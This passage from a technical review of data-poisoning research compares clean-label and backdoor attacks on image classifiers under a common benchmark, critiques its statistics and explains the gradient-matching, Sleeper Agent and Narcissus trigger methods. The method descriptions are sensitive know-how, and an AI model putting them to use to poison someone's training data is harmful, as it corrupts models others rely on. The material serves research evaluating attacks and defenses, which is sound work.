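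With some training methods, the number of poisons an attack needs can also grow with the training set. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if an accurate prediction requires at least $n$ clean examples, the best possible defense for a training set of size $N$ can tolerate a number of poisons proportional to $N/n$. The paper proves this for several simple classification problems. Under the conjecture, 100 times as much data would let the best defense withstand 100 times as many poisons. One method that approaches this limit trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote, so each poison can influence only one vote. Ordinary training uses all the data to train a single model, which every poison can influence.

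## Scoring the attacks under one protocol

Changing one condition at a time shows what an attack depends on, but it can't establish which attack is strongest because each baseline keeps its own network, training data and number of poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore wrote a common protocol and scored six attacks under it: the four baseline attacks, Bullseye Polytope, and the gradient-matching attack Witches' Brew.

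### The protocol step by step

Each trial has four steps:

1. Take the target image and base images that a fixed random seed assigns to this trial. The target comes from the test set and the base images from the training set.
2. Make the poisons, using a network that the benchmark supplies to the attacker. No pixel value may differ from the base image by more than 8/255. A backdoor attack may use any trigger patch of 5 by 5 pixels.
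3. Put the poisons in the training set and train the victim on a fixed schedule.
4. Check whether the victim gives the target the attacker's label. For a backdoor attack, paste the trigger onto the target first.

The score is the percentage of trials that succeed. There are four versions of the test:

| | CIFAR-10, transfer learning | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, transfer learning | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
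|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | CIFAR-100 | None | First 100 classes | None |
| Victim's training images | 2,500 | 50,000 | About 50,000, from the other 100 classes | About 100,000 |
| Poisons | 25 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Share of training set | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Share of base class | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| White-box victim | ResNet-18 | – | VGG16 | – |
| Other victims | VGG11, MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18, VGG11, MobileNetV2 | ResNet-34, MobileNetV2 | VGG16 |
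| Epochs on poisoned data | 40 | 200 | 40 | 200 |
| Trials | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 |

In transfer learning, the black-box score is the average over two networks the attacker has not seen. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the score is the average over three networks, one of which has the same design as the attacker's.

All training uses SGD with momentum and batches of 128 images. Pre-training and training from scratch start with a learning rate of 0.1 and include normalization, random crops and flips. Pre-training takes 400 epochs on CIFAR-100 and 200 on TinyImageNet. Training of the last layer starts with a learning rate of 0.01, which drops to 0.001 after 30 epochs.

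All base images for an attack come from one class, and a TinyImageNet class has only 500 training images. The attacker therefore controls half of that class, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10. This may be one reason why some attacks score higher on TinyImageNet, even though its tests look stricter because poisons make up a smaller share of the training set. The difference also makes a direct comparison between the two datasets unreliable.

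Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the number of poisons for CIFAR-10 transfer learning partly so that researchers with modest computing resources could run the test. They cut the slowest test to 25 trials for the same reason.

### Why every attack gets the same targets

With a fixed seed, no attack can score well by drawing easy targets. It also allows a more precise comparison between attacks, provided that the tester keeps the result of every trial. Let $a$ be the number of trials in which only attack A succeeds and $b$ the number in which only attack B does. Over $N$ trials, the difference between their success rates is $(a-b)/N$, with a standard error of

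$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{N}} .$$

For example, Convex Polytope scored 33% and Feature Collision 22% in white-box transfer learning on CIFAR-10. If the two sets of trials were independent, the 11-point gap would have a standard error of 6.3 points, so it could be due to chance. But if Convex Polytope succeeded in all 22 trials where Feature Collision did, plus 11 more, then $a=11$ and $b=0$, the standard error is only 3.1 points, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives only totals, so a reader cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

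Even with the seed, the scores still depend partly on luck. The baselines drew one of ten trained networks for each trial, whereas the common protocol gives the attacker the weights of one particular network. A white-box score therefore measures attacks on that network only, and its error margin does not include the variation between networks.

### Why entrants must publish their poisons

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues also keep a public leaderboard, where anyone can submit a new attack. Entrants download the list of targets and base images, make 100 batches of poisons, and run a script that trains the victim models. To be listed, they must also publish their poisoned datasets so that others can check the result without making new poisons.

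When an entrant publishes both the poisons and the code that makes them, an outsider can narrow down why a result fails to replicate. If victims the outsider trains on the published poisons give a much lower score, the problem lies in the victim's training or in how successes were counted. If the score holds up but new poisons from the code do worse, the problem lies in how the poisons are made. The outsider can also check whether every pixel is within the limit, look at the images, and easily train victims that the benchmark does not include, because the test script accepts unofficial settings.

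It is hard to tell from published poisons how the entrant made them, however. The targets are public, so an entrant could make several batches for each target, train a victim on each and submit the batch that worked. This is fair in the white-box test, since a real attacker with the victim's extractor could do the same, but it would defeat the purpose of the black-box test. The weights of the benchmark's pre-trained networks are also public, so an entrant could make the poisons on the networks that are supposed to be unknown. A tester could guard against this by adding a victim whose weights are not public.

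The rule applies to new entries. The repository contains one sample folder of poisons, and the leaderboard lists the same six attacks as the paper.

### The scores

These are the scores from the main table of the paper, in percent:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, white-box | TinyImageNet, black-box | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
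| Feature Collision | 22 | 7 | 1.33 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.67 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.67 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the averages come from these results:

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
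|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Convex Polytope | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Witches' Brew | 45 | 25 | 8 |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Against victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, five of the six attacks have average success rates below 3%, and only Witches' Brew clearly works. It averages 26%, but its success rate ranges from 45% on victims with the attacker's own network design to 8% on VGG11, so a different mix of victims could easily have produced an average of 15% or 40%. Feature Collision reached 3% on VGG11, and the 5-point gap between it and Witches' Brew there could be chance.

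Bullseye Polytope is the strongest attack in white-box transfer learning, where the attacker has the victim's feature extractor. It succeeds 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 100% on TinyImageNet. When the victim uses a different network, those rates fall to 8.5% and 10.5%.

Bullseye Polytope has the highest score in four of the table's six columns, so the results are less mixed than Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest when they write that the attacks "are not easily ranked" because the strongest attack in one setting is not the strongest in another. In a fifth column, black-box transfer learning on CIFAR-10, Hidden-Trigger Backdoor leads by 19 successes to 17 in 200 training runs, which is effectively a tie. Witches' Brew is clearly ahead only when victims train from scratch on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope's lead of 44% to 32% comes from 11 successes against 8, and the gap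 is smaller than its standard error of about 14 points.

The common protocol also reveals a difference that the original papers did not. When the victim trained just the last layer, Aghakhani and colleagues had found the plain version of their attack only about 5 points better than Convex Polytope. In the common white-box test, the gap is 85% to 33%. The last layer may explain part of it. If the target's feature vector is a weighted average of the $k$ poisons' vectors, with weights $c_j$ that sum to 1, then any linear score $s$ satisfies

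$$s(x_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,s(x_p^{(j)}) .$$

Bullseye Polytope sets every weight $c_j$ to $1/k$, so with 25 poisons the target gets the poisons' average score. If the victim fails to fit a few of them, it makes little difference. In Convex Polytope, a few poisons can have most of the weight, and the attack may fail if the victim misclassifies those.

### Comparing low scores with chance

Some of the low scores are no higher than a model trained on clean data would produce by mistake. If errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on all of CIFAR-10 without poisons assigns the attacker's label to a random target 0.56% of the time, and a MobileNetV2 does so 0.74% of the time. The paper gives no accuracy for a VGG11 trained this way, but if its rate is similar, 300 training runs without poisons would produce about 2 apparent successes.

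In those 300 runs, Convex Polytope had 2 successes, Clean-Label Backdoor 3, Feature Collision 4 and Bullseye Polytope 7. One would expect two or three successes with no attack. Seven would be rare without an attack if the runs were independent, but each target appears in three runs. Three hard targets that all three networks tend to misclassify could produce most of those seven successes. The appendix gives an error margin of 5 points for all five of the low averages, so these attacks cannot be ranked by their scores.

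In transfer learning, the clean ResNet-18 is less accurate, and the success rate expected without poisons is about 2.2%. Feature Collision, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope score far above that rate in the white-box test. Clean-Label Backdoor's 5% could still be due to chance.

The black-box scores are harder to interpret. The same calculation gives an average of 2.5% for VGG11 and MobileNetV2, but every attack scored between 6.5% and 9.5%. The white-box scores range from 5% to 85%, so it is odd that the black-box scores are so close together. Clean-Label Backdoor even scored higher in the black-box test than in the white-box one. One possible cause is that the attacks share a list of targets, so if a clean VGG11 already gives a target the attacker's label, that trial counts as a success for every attack. The 2.5% estimate is for an average list, and this one may contain more such targets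 than usual, although chance alone would seldom raise the rate to 6.5%.

These scores lack a no-poison control for the same 100 trials. Running one would take much less work than scoring a new attack, since no poisons would have to be made, and would show whether the shared list explains the scores. For the backdoor attacks, the control should include the trigger, since a 5-by-5-pixel patch covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image. If the patch lowered a clean model's accuracy from 80% to 50%, for example, the expected success rate without poisons would rise from 2.2% to 5.6%.

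On TinyImageNet, chance matters much less because there are many more wrong labels. The VGG16 trained on all 200 classes is 58.72% accurate, so it gives a random target the attacker's label by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials and Witches' Brew in 8, far too often to be explained by chance. Feature Collision's 4% is a single success, and the probability of seeing one in 25 trials without poisons is about 5%.

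### Discrepancies in the published scores

The main table and the appendix of the paper disagree about four attacks in CIFAR-10 transfer learning:

| Attack | White-box, main table | White-box, appendix | Black-box, main table | Black-box, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 16% | 7% | 3.5% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 24% | 7% | 4.5% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 5% | 3% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
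| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 10% | 2% | 9.5% | 4% |

The appendix probably contains results from an earlier run. Its black-box scores for Feature Collision and Convex Polytope also appear in the first version of the paper, in the comparison of poisons made on one network with poisons made on several. The main table's white-box scores match both the leaderboard and the experiment on training-set size, so they are better to cite.

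Most of the gaps are individually small enough to be chance. The 6-point gap for Feature Collision, for example, has a standard error of 5.5 points. But all eight scores are higher in the main table, which would rarely happen by chance, so something probably changed between the two runs. A new list of targets could explain this, since it would move every attack's score. It would also explain why the black-box scores are close together within each run but at different levels in the two runs.

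The older figures are more consistent with the tests of larger budgets. Convex Polytope succeeded in 24% of white-box trials with 50 poisons, so a success rate of 33% with only 25 is surprising, while the older figure of 24% is not. Testers showing how success grows with the number of poisons should therefore not combine the main table with the budget experiment.

For Feature Collision in the black-box test on TinyImageNet, the leaderboard lists 32.0%, but the paper lists 2.0% in both its main table and its appendix. The appendix also gives an error margin of 5 points, which is correct for 100 trials with fewer than five successes, whereas a score of 32% would have a margin of 4.7 points. The paper's figure is therefore more likely to be right, and the leaderboard's may have an extra digit.

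The from-scratch average for Hidden-Trigger Backdoor is also wrong, or one of its parts is. The three networks scored 0%, 4% and 1%, and

$$\frac{0+4+1}{3}\approx1.67,$$

while both the paper and the leaderboard give 2.67%. Finally, the leaderboard labels the network for training from scratch on TinyImageNet as VGG11, but the paper describes a VGG16. Anyone who wants to compare a new attack with those scores needs to know which it was.

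None of these errors changes the main results. Whichever figures are right, five attacks average below 3% from scratch on CIFAR-10, and Bullseye Polytope leads by a wide margin in white-box transfer learning. Two smaller conclusions depend on the disputed figures. If Hidden-Trigger Backdoor scored 2% in the white-box test, there is no sign that it worked, but a score of 10% would be well above the rate expected from ordinary mistakes. If Feature Collision reached 32% against unknown networks on TinyImageNet, it was three times as successful there as Bullseye Polytope, and black-box scores were not uniformly low. Re-running that test would show whether the 32% figure is right.

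### Were the attacks adjusted to the new conditions?

An attack can get a low score because it cannot work under the common conditions, or because nobody adapted it to them. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe how they made the poisons for the four baselines, but they don't mention searching for better settings under the common protocol. For Feature Collision, they used a step size of 0.0001 and up to 1,200 rounds. For Convex Polytope, they used Adam with a learning rate of 0.04 and up to 4,000 rounds.

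Settings chosen for an attack's original limit on pixel changes can be a poor fit for a new limit. Adam changes each pixel value by roughly the learning rate in each round. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a rate of 0.04 is about 10/255, which is less than half of Convex Polytope's original limit of 25.5/255 but more than the new limit of 8/255. A single round could then move an unchanged pixel to the edge of the allowed range, and a smaller rate might produce better poisons. The harm was probably modest in this case, since Convex Polytope still succeeded in 80% of trials when its baseline was re-run with only the limit changed, presumably at the same learning rate.

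The objection is much stronger for Clean-Label Backdoor. Under the common protocol, no part of a poison may differ from its base image by more than 8/255, so the victim trains on a very faint trigger. The protocol also allows only a 5-by-5 patch, which appears to exclude the four-corner trigger that withstands crops and flips, so the attack's 1% score doesn't measure that version.

Schwarzschild and colleagues were also inconsistent about which settings to test each attack in. They left Witches' Brew out of the transfer-learning tests because its original paper does not consider transfer learning. By that standard, Clean-Label Backdoor would have no transfer-learning scores either, and Feature Collision, Convex Polytope and Hidden-Trigger Backdoor would have no scores for training from scratch. An attacker may not know how the victim trains, which is a good reason to test attacks, including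 Witches' Brew, outside their intended settings.

Adjusting every attack would have taken a lot of computing time. On an NVIDIA 4090 graphics processor, Xu and colleagues needed 40 seconds to run one Feature Collision attack, 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope and more than an hour for Convex Polytope, which they left out of their study for that reason. At those speeds, 100 trials take about 1.1 hours for Feature Collision and over 100 hours for Convex Polytope. Trying ten settings for Convex Polytope would occupy one processor for about six weeks. When victim networks are trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, each setting also requires 60,000 epochs of victim training, because each of the 100 trials trains three networks for 200 epochs each.

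A tester could run a less demanding test by tuning each attack on a few dozen targets that are not on the official list, giving every attack the same computing time, and using the official targets only for the final score. Keeping the two sets separate matters because settings chosen on the official list would fit its 100 targets better than new ones. For the black-box test, the tester would also have to tune on networks other than the official victims.

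The benchmark's untuned scores are useful because they show whether a published attack works on an ordinary victim, which many readers want to know. The baselines had already shown that the code for four of the attacks makes effective poisons. The leaderboard is also open, so anyone who thinks an attack deserves a higher score can submit better poisons. But untuned scores are not enough to conclude that a type of attack does not work.

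The benchmark's highest scores depend on which attacks had been published when it was run. Bullseye Polytope, a small change to Convex Polytope, scored 85% in the white-box test on CIFAR-10, while Convex Polytope scored 33%. If the benchmark had appeared before Bullseye Polytope, the highest score in that test would have been 33%, and a reader might have concluded that clean-label attacks on transfer learning mostly fail under a limit of 8/255. Similarly, the best score for training from scratch on CIFAR-10 would have been below 3% without Witches' Brew.

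Later researchers sometimes take the broader reading. Xu and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that black-box attacks using substitute networks "suffer a severe performance drop". Results under the common protocol support this only for poisons made on a single network, and making them on several networks reduces the drop.

### Two versions of the abstract

Schwarzschild and colleagues softened their abstract before publication. In an early version, they called the impressive results of poisoning attacks "in large part, artifacts of inconsistent experimental design". They added that researchers had tested the attacks in "contrived scenarios" and that "many fail in more realistic settings".

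In the published abstract, Schwarzschild and colleagues write that the attacks are "highly sensitive to variations in the testing setup" and "may not generalize to realistic settings". They also call the earlier papers "valuable prototypes for data poisoning".

The published wording is closer to the evidence. The earlier word "artifacts" suggests that the original success rates were not real, but the baselines reached between 69% and 92% in setups close to the original ones. Inconsistent design makes rates from different papers impossible to compare, but it can't make them high. The high rates came from conditions that suited each attack, such as training without augmentation. The early phrase "many fail" is still accurate for the attacks in the form that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested, and for training from scratch on CIFAR-10 it describes the scores better than "may not generalize".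 Their conclusion that many methods "do not pose a practical threat" goes further than the evidence, because a practical attacker would adjust the poisons to the victim they expect.

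## Attacks that kept their effect and re-runs that differ

Witches' Brew was the only attack that clearly worked against victim models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 under the common protocol. Geiping and colleagues had designed it for such models, including those trained with cropped and flipped images. Two later backdoor attacks, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus, also work under those conditions. However, results from later re-runs of the benchmark's attacks sometimes differ from its scores, most of all for Witches' Brew.

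### Matching the target's gradient

Gradient matching poisons a model with correctly labeled images. The attacker takes images from the class they want the model to assign to the target, and alters them until training on them moves the weights in the same direction as training on the target with that wrong label.

In the earlier notation, the gradient from the mislabeled target is

$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big),$$

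and the gradient from the $P$ poisons is

$$g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The attacker changes the pixels to minimise

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula ignores their lengths because these vary so much during training that no fixed set of poisons could match them throughout. When Geiping and colleagues matched length as well as direction, the success rate on a ResNet-18 fell from 91.25% to 61.25%, although matching both worked better on very narrow networks.

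The attacker computes both gradients on a network with fixed weights, already trained on clean data. Each of 250 steps changes the pixels to lower $\mathcal{B}$ and clips the changes to the perturbation limit. A step uses only the poisons and the target, so the compute it needs does not grow with the rest of the training set.

To see how this steers the victim, let $A(\theta)$ be the loss on the target with the attacker's label, $g$ the victim's ordinary training gradient, and $\gamma$ the angle between $g$ and $g_t$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives approximately

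$$A(\theta-\eta g)\approx A(\theta)-\eta\,\|g\|\,\|g_t\|\cos\gamma .$$

If the cosine is positive, a small step lowers $A$, even though the victim is only trying to fit the training set. Even a weak alignment can be enough over many steps. With gradients of length 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.05, each step lowers $A$ by 0.005. If those values stayed constant, 200 steps would lower $A$ by 1 and multiply the probability of the wrong label by about 2.7.

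The approximation breaks down for large steps. If $\Lambda$ limits how fast the gradient of $A$ can change, then $A$ is certain to fall whenever

$$\eta\,\Lambda<2\cos\gamma\,\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|g\|}.$$

Geiping and colleagues prove a slightly different version of this. They invert the ratio of the two lengths in the printed theorem but state it correctly in the proof.

The proof assumes that the cosine stays positive for nearly all of training, but the attacker optimises it for only one set of weights, so the alignment isn't guaranteed to carry over to the weights the victim's model passes through. In practice it seems to carry over. The average cosine was positive for both a clean and a poisoned ResNet-18 in the first phase of training, but after that it stayed positive only for the poisoned one.

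Geiping and colleagues also tested whether the gradient objective itself made the difference. They kept the rest of their method and replaced the objective with those of Bullseye Polytope and Feature Collision, always training the victim from scratch with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned:

| Objective | ResNet-18, limit 16/255 | Six-layer network, limit 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% | 86.25% |
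| Bullseye Polytope | 3.75% | 78.75% |
| Feature Collision | 1.25% | 52.5% |

Only gradient matching worked on the ResNet-18. All three attacks worked on the small network with a loose limit on pixel changes, so feature collision attacks can work on a network trained from scratch if the network is shallow enough and the limit is loose enough.

### What helps the poisons survive augmentation

A victim who crops and flips the poisons changes their gradients. The attacker therefore randomly shifts, crops and sometimes flips every poison at each step, and backpropagates through these changes to the stored pixels. The resulting poisons work on average over many shifted versions of the picture.

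On a ResNet-18 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, poisons made without data augmentation succeeded 100% of the time when the victim trained without augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim trained with it. Adding augmentation to the poison optimization raised success against the augmenting victim to 91.25%. The initial drop resembles what crops and flips did to the benchmark's baselines, and the recovery shows that an attacker who expects them can largely undo their effect.

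Poisons made on eight networks instead of one, without augmentation in the optimization, had a 78.75% success rate. The paper's table lists this result under victims trained without augmentation. That is probably a mistake, since poisons made on a single network already reached 100% against those victims, and the paper presents augmentation as a replacement for the eight networks.

The attacker also repeats the optimization from eight random starting points and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$. Adding restarts improved the success rate without requiring more trained networks. Stopping after 50 steps instead of 250 cut the rate from 91.25% to 40%.

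These CIFAR-10 rates come from 80 victim models but only ten targets, each attacked eight times. Their standard errors, calculated across the ten targets, are mostly between 4 and 12 points. Geiping and colleagues tuned the attack on one set of random targets and measured it on another, so it was not tuned to the targets in the final test.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, the attack succeeded in 80% of trials against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 0.05% of the training images poisoned and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The trials covered ten targets with one victim model each, so the standard error is about 13 percentage points.

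A share of 0.05% is about 640 images, or half of the class that the attacker wants predicted. The Google Images count suggested that one source might supply only a tenth of a class. The result shows that gradient matching works on large images and a large training set, but an attacker with a single website would probably have far fewer poisons.

Making the poisons took less than four hours of GPU time, partly because the attacker can download a network already trained on ImageNet instead of training one. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days to do the same job.

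They also tested a victim who collects only part of the poisoned dataset, as someone downloading images from the web might. The attack succeeded in all five runs with a random half of the data removed, and in three of five with 70% removed.

Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on uploaded images without revealing the network, was a harder test. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a limit of 32/255, the model gave the target the attacker's label in one of five runs, a 20% success rate by the definition used for the other attacks. The attacker's label was among the model's five most likely labels in all five runs.

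### The benchmark scores by network

Geiping and colleagues ran the same from-scratch test as Schwarzschild and colleagues, and also tried poisons made on several networks:

| Poisons made on | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 (benchmark paper) | 45% | 25% | 8% | 26% |
| One ResNet-18 (attack's own paper) | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33% |
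| Two networks of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

The two papers report different figures only for MobileNetV2. The 11-point gap has a standard error of 6.5 points, so it could be due to chance. But the other two figures are identical in both papers, which would be very unlikely if all three experiments had been re-run. Someone probably re-ran or corrected only the MobileNetV2 result.

Adding three more ResNet-18s did not improve the attack's success rate on VGG11, but including two VGG11s raised it from 8% to 35%. That attacker knew all three possible designs, so the 40.67% average does not apply to attacks on an unknown network.

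Even the strongest from-scratch attack fell from a 90% success rate on a ResNet-18 in its own paper to 45% under the common protocol, which halves the perturbation limit and trains the victim for 200 epochs instead of 40. The lower limit also makes it more important how long the attacker trains the network used to make the poisons. At a limit of 16/255, 20 epochs could be enough, but at 8/255 the success rate kept rising with more training.

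### Sleeper Agent

Sleeper Agent applies gradient matching to backdoors. Souri and colleagues replace the mislabeled target with many images from one source class, each carrying the trigger and the attacker's label, and average their gradients. They then alter images that really belong to the attacker's chosen class so that their gradients match that average. As in Hidden-Trigger Backdoor, the trigger never appears in the training set, but Sleeper Agent's victim model trains from scratch.

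Plain gradient matching was not enough. Souri and colleagues measured the effect of three additions on a ResNet-18:

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trigger always in one corner | 19% |
| Trigger at random positions | 34% |
| Random positions, with retraining | 59% |
| Random positions, with selected images | 63% |
| All three | 85% |

In retraining, the attacker pauses the optimization four times to train the substitute network again on the current poisons, then continues with the new weights. The substitute then resembles a model trained on poisoned data, which addresses the weak point of gradient matching. In selection, the attacker poisons the images with the largest gradients because they can influence training most.

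The 85% success rate has a standard error of about 6 points. It applies to CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and an 8-by-8-pixel trigger. The victim trained with SGD, crops and flips for 80 epochs, and the attacker knew the network's design. The rate was 25% with 50 poisons, and 37% with 500 poisons and the benchmark's limit of 8/255. The 37% is far above the benchmark's from-scratch scores for the two older backdoor attacks, but the benchmark allows only a 5-by-5 trigger.

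Poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time on MobileNetV2 and VGG11. When Souri and colleagues instead made them on two MobileNetV2s and two ResNet-34s, the poisons succeeded 70% of the time on ResNet-18 and 46% on VGG11, neither of which was used to make them. This is clearer evidence that using several networks helps the attack than the benchmark's own test, where the attacker's networks may have included the victims.

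On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images gave 44% with a limit of 16/255 and 28% with a limit of 8/255.

Souri and colleagues also re-ran the two older backdoor attacks from scratch on the same class pairs, with a limit of 16/255 and 1% of the data poisoned. Averaged over three networks, Hidden-Trigger Backdoor succeeded on 4.09% of triggered images and Clean-Label Backdoor on 3.66%, compared with 80.47% for Sleeper Agent, so the benchmark's stricter limit of 8/255 cannot be the only reason for the older attacks' low scores. The re-run is not fully independent, because Goldblum and Goldstein worked on both papers and the Clean-Label Backdoor code came from the benchmark. Souri and colleagues also made the Clean-Label Backdoor changes fainter to fit the limit, so the re-run does not show how well a fully visible trigger would work.

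### Narcissus

Both of the benchmark's backdoor attacks, and Sleeper Agent too, use an arbitrary patch as the trigger. *Narcissus* instead computes a trigger that already looks like the desired class to a network. If $\theta'$ are the weights of a substitute network, the trigger is

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta,\theta'),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big),$$

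where the sum runs over images of the class the attacker wants predicted. Adding $\delta^*$ to a picture of a bird makes the substitute more certain that it is a bird. The attacker adds this one pattern to a few bird images and leaves their labels alone. The victim has little to learn, because the pattern already resembles features that indicate a bird.

The attacker needs images of only that one class from the victim's task. For the CIFAR-10 test, the substitute network trained first on TinyImageNet and then for five epochs on the bird images.

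The victim model was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for 200 epochs with SGD, crops and flips. When 25 of its 50,000 training images were poisoned, with perturbations limited to 16/255, it labeled 97.36% of triggered images from other classes as "bird". On TinyImageNet, 50 poisons gave a success rate of 85.81%. Changing the design of the substitute or victim model mattered little, and success rates for nine pairings on CIFAR-10 ranged from 82% to 100%. With a perturbation limit of 2/255, the success rate was still about 31%.

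At test time the attacker triples the strength of the trigger, to 48/255. A strong pattern optimised to look like a bird might fool a clean model too, so testing the tripled trigger on a clean model is especially important for showing how much of the 97% success rate comes from the poisons. The paper lists a success rate of 0.44% for a clean model, but this may have been measured on images without the trigger. That model is 95.59% accurate, so its ordinary mistakes would already give about 0.49% if they were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels.

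In the same comparison, Sleeper Agent succeeded on only 6% of triggered images. That does not contradict its 85% success rate elsewhere with 500 poisons, because *Narcissus* gave every attack only 25, and Sleeper Agent's success rate had already fallen to 25% with 50 poisons.

Neither new attack has a score under the common protocol. Narcissus could not be scored without changes, because its trigger covers the whole image and the protocol allows only a small patch.

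### A re-run from 2026

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a method for finding and removing poisons. To measure its benefit, they first ran the attacks without any defense. They write that they followed the 2021 benchmark for three triggerless attacks, and report these rates from 20 trials each on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 | Limit 22/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
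| Feature Collision, transfer learning | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Bullseye Polytope, transfer learning | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 75% | 95% | 100% |

At 8/255, the benchmark's scores for a victim with the attacker's network are 22%, 85% and 45%.

Feature Collision succeeded in 3 of 20 trials (15%), which is consistent with the benchmark's 22%. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in all 20. An attack with a true success rate of 85% would succeed in all 20 about 4% of the time, so the perfect result could be due to chance, but that is not very likely.

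The two transfer-learning tests also differ in setup. Han and colleagues used 500 poisons in 50,000 images, while the benchmark uses 25 in 2,500. Their last training stage started with a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Their undefended models were about 94.6% accurate, compared with 80.4% for the benchmark's ResNet-18. An extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and then frozen would be unlikely to reach 94.6% on CIFAR-10, so probably either their extractor had already been trained on CIFAR-10 or the victim retrained all of it.

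Both tests use 1% poisons, but the effect of a larger training set on Feature Collision depends on whether the feature extractor is frozen. Feature Collision's similar scores in the two papers may therefore be a coincidence, and Bullseye Polytope's score of 100% does not show that the attack is stronger than the benchmark found.

Their re-run of Narcissus, which used the published code instead of the benchmark's protocol, had a 91.2% success rate over ten runs. This independently confirms that the attack works on models trained from scratch, although they used 500 poisons and the original attack reached 97.36% with only 25. They also obtained success rates of 90% to 94% without defenses using Wicked Oddities, a method that keeps a fixed trigger and selects which images of a class to poison. As with Sleeper Agent, the choice of base images seems to matter a lot.

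### Is the gap between 45% and 75% due to chance?

Gradient matching is the most puzzling case because the results differ even though the stated conditions match so well. Both tests used CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255, 500 poisons, and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for 200 epochs with SGD and batches of 128. The attack succeeded in 45 of 100 trials in one test and 15 of 20 in the other.

The standard error of the difference is

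$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{100}+\frac{0.75\times0.25}{20}}\approx0.109 .$$

The 30-point gap is about 2.75 standard errors. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller run, whose standard error is nearly 10 points.

With only 20 trials, this formula is a little optimistic. A stricter calculation assumes that both runs had the same true rate, which the combined data put at 60 in 120, or 50%. The standard error is then

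$$\sqrt{0.5\times0.5\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{20}\right)}\approx0.122,$$

and the gap is about 2.4 standard errors. An exact count of the possible outcomes puts the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, at about 1 in 40. Chance alone is thus an unlikely explanation, though not an impossible one, and it may well have enlarged a smaller real difference.

The victim models in both tests almost certainly used augmentation. Han and colleagues' undefended models reached 94.87% accuracy, close to the 94.96% that the benchmark's ResNet-18 reaches with crops and flips, and well above the roughly 87% it reaches without them.

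A difference in how the poisons were made is a more likely cause. Han and colleagues do not state how many networks they used to make them, how many restarts they ran or how long they trained those networks. Using four networks raised the attack's own benchmark score on ResNet-18 from 45% to 55%. If that explains part of the difference, the remaining 20-point gap would be only 1.8 standard errors. A better-trained substitute network could also help, because its training matters most at this limit. At 16/255, where it matters less, the two papers agree closely, with 95% for Han and colleagues and 90% for Geiping and colleagues.

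The two tests may also have used different lists of targets, and Xu and colleagues found that targets vary widely in difficulty. If the 20 happened to include many easy targets, the calculation above already allows for that as chance, provided that the researchers drew them at random.

Running the 2026 poisons through the benchmark's own test script would show whether the poisons or the victims' training made the difference.

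### Counting poisons that do nothing

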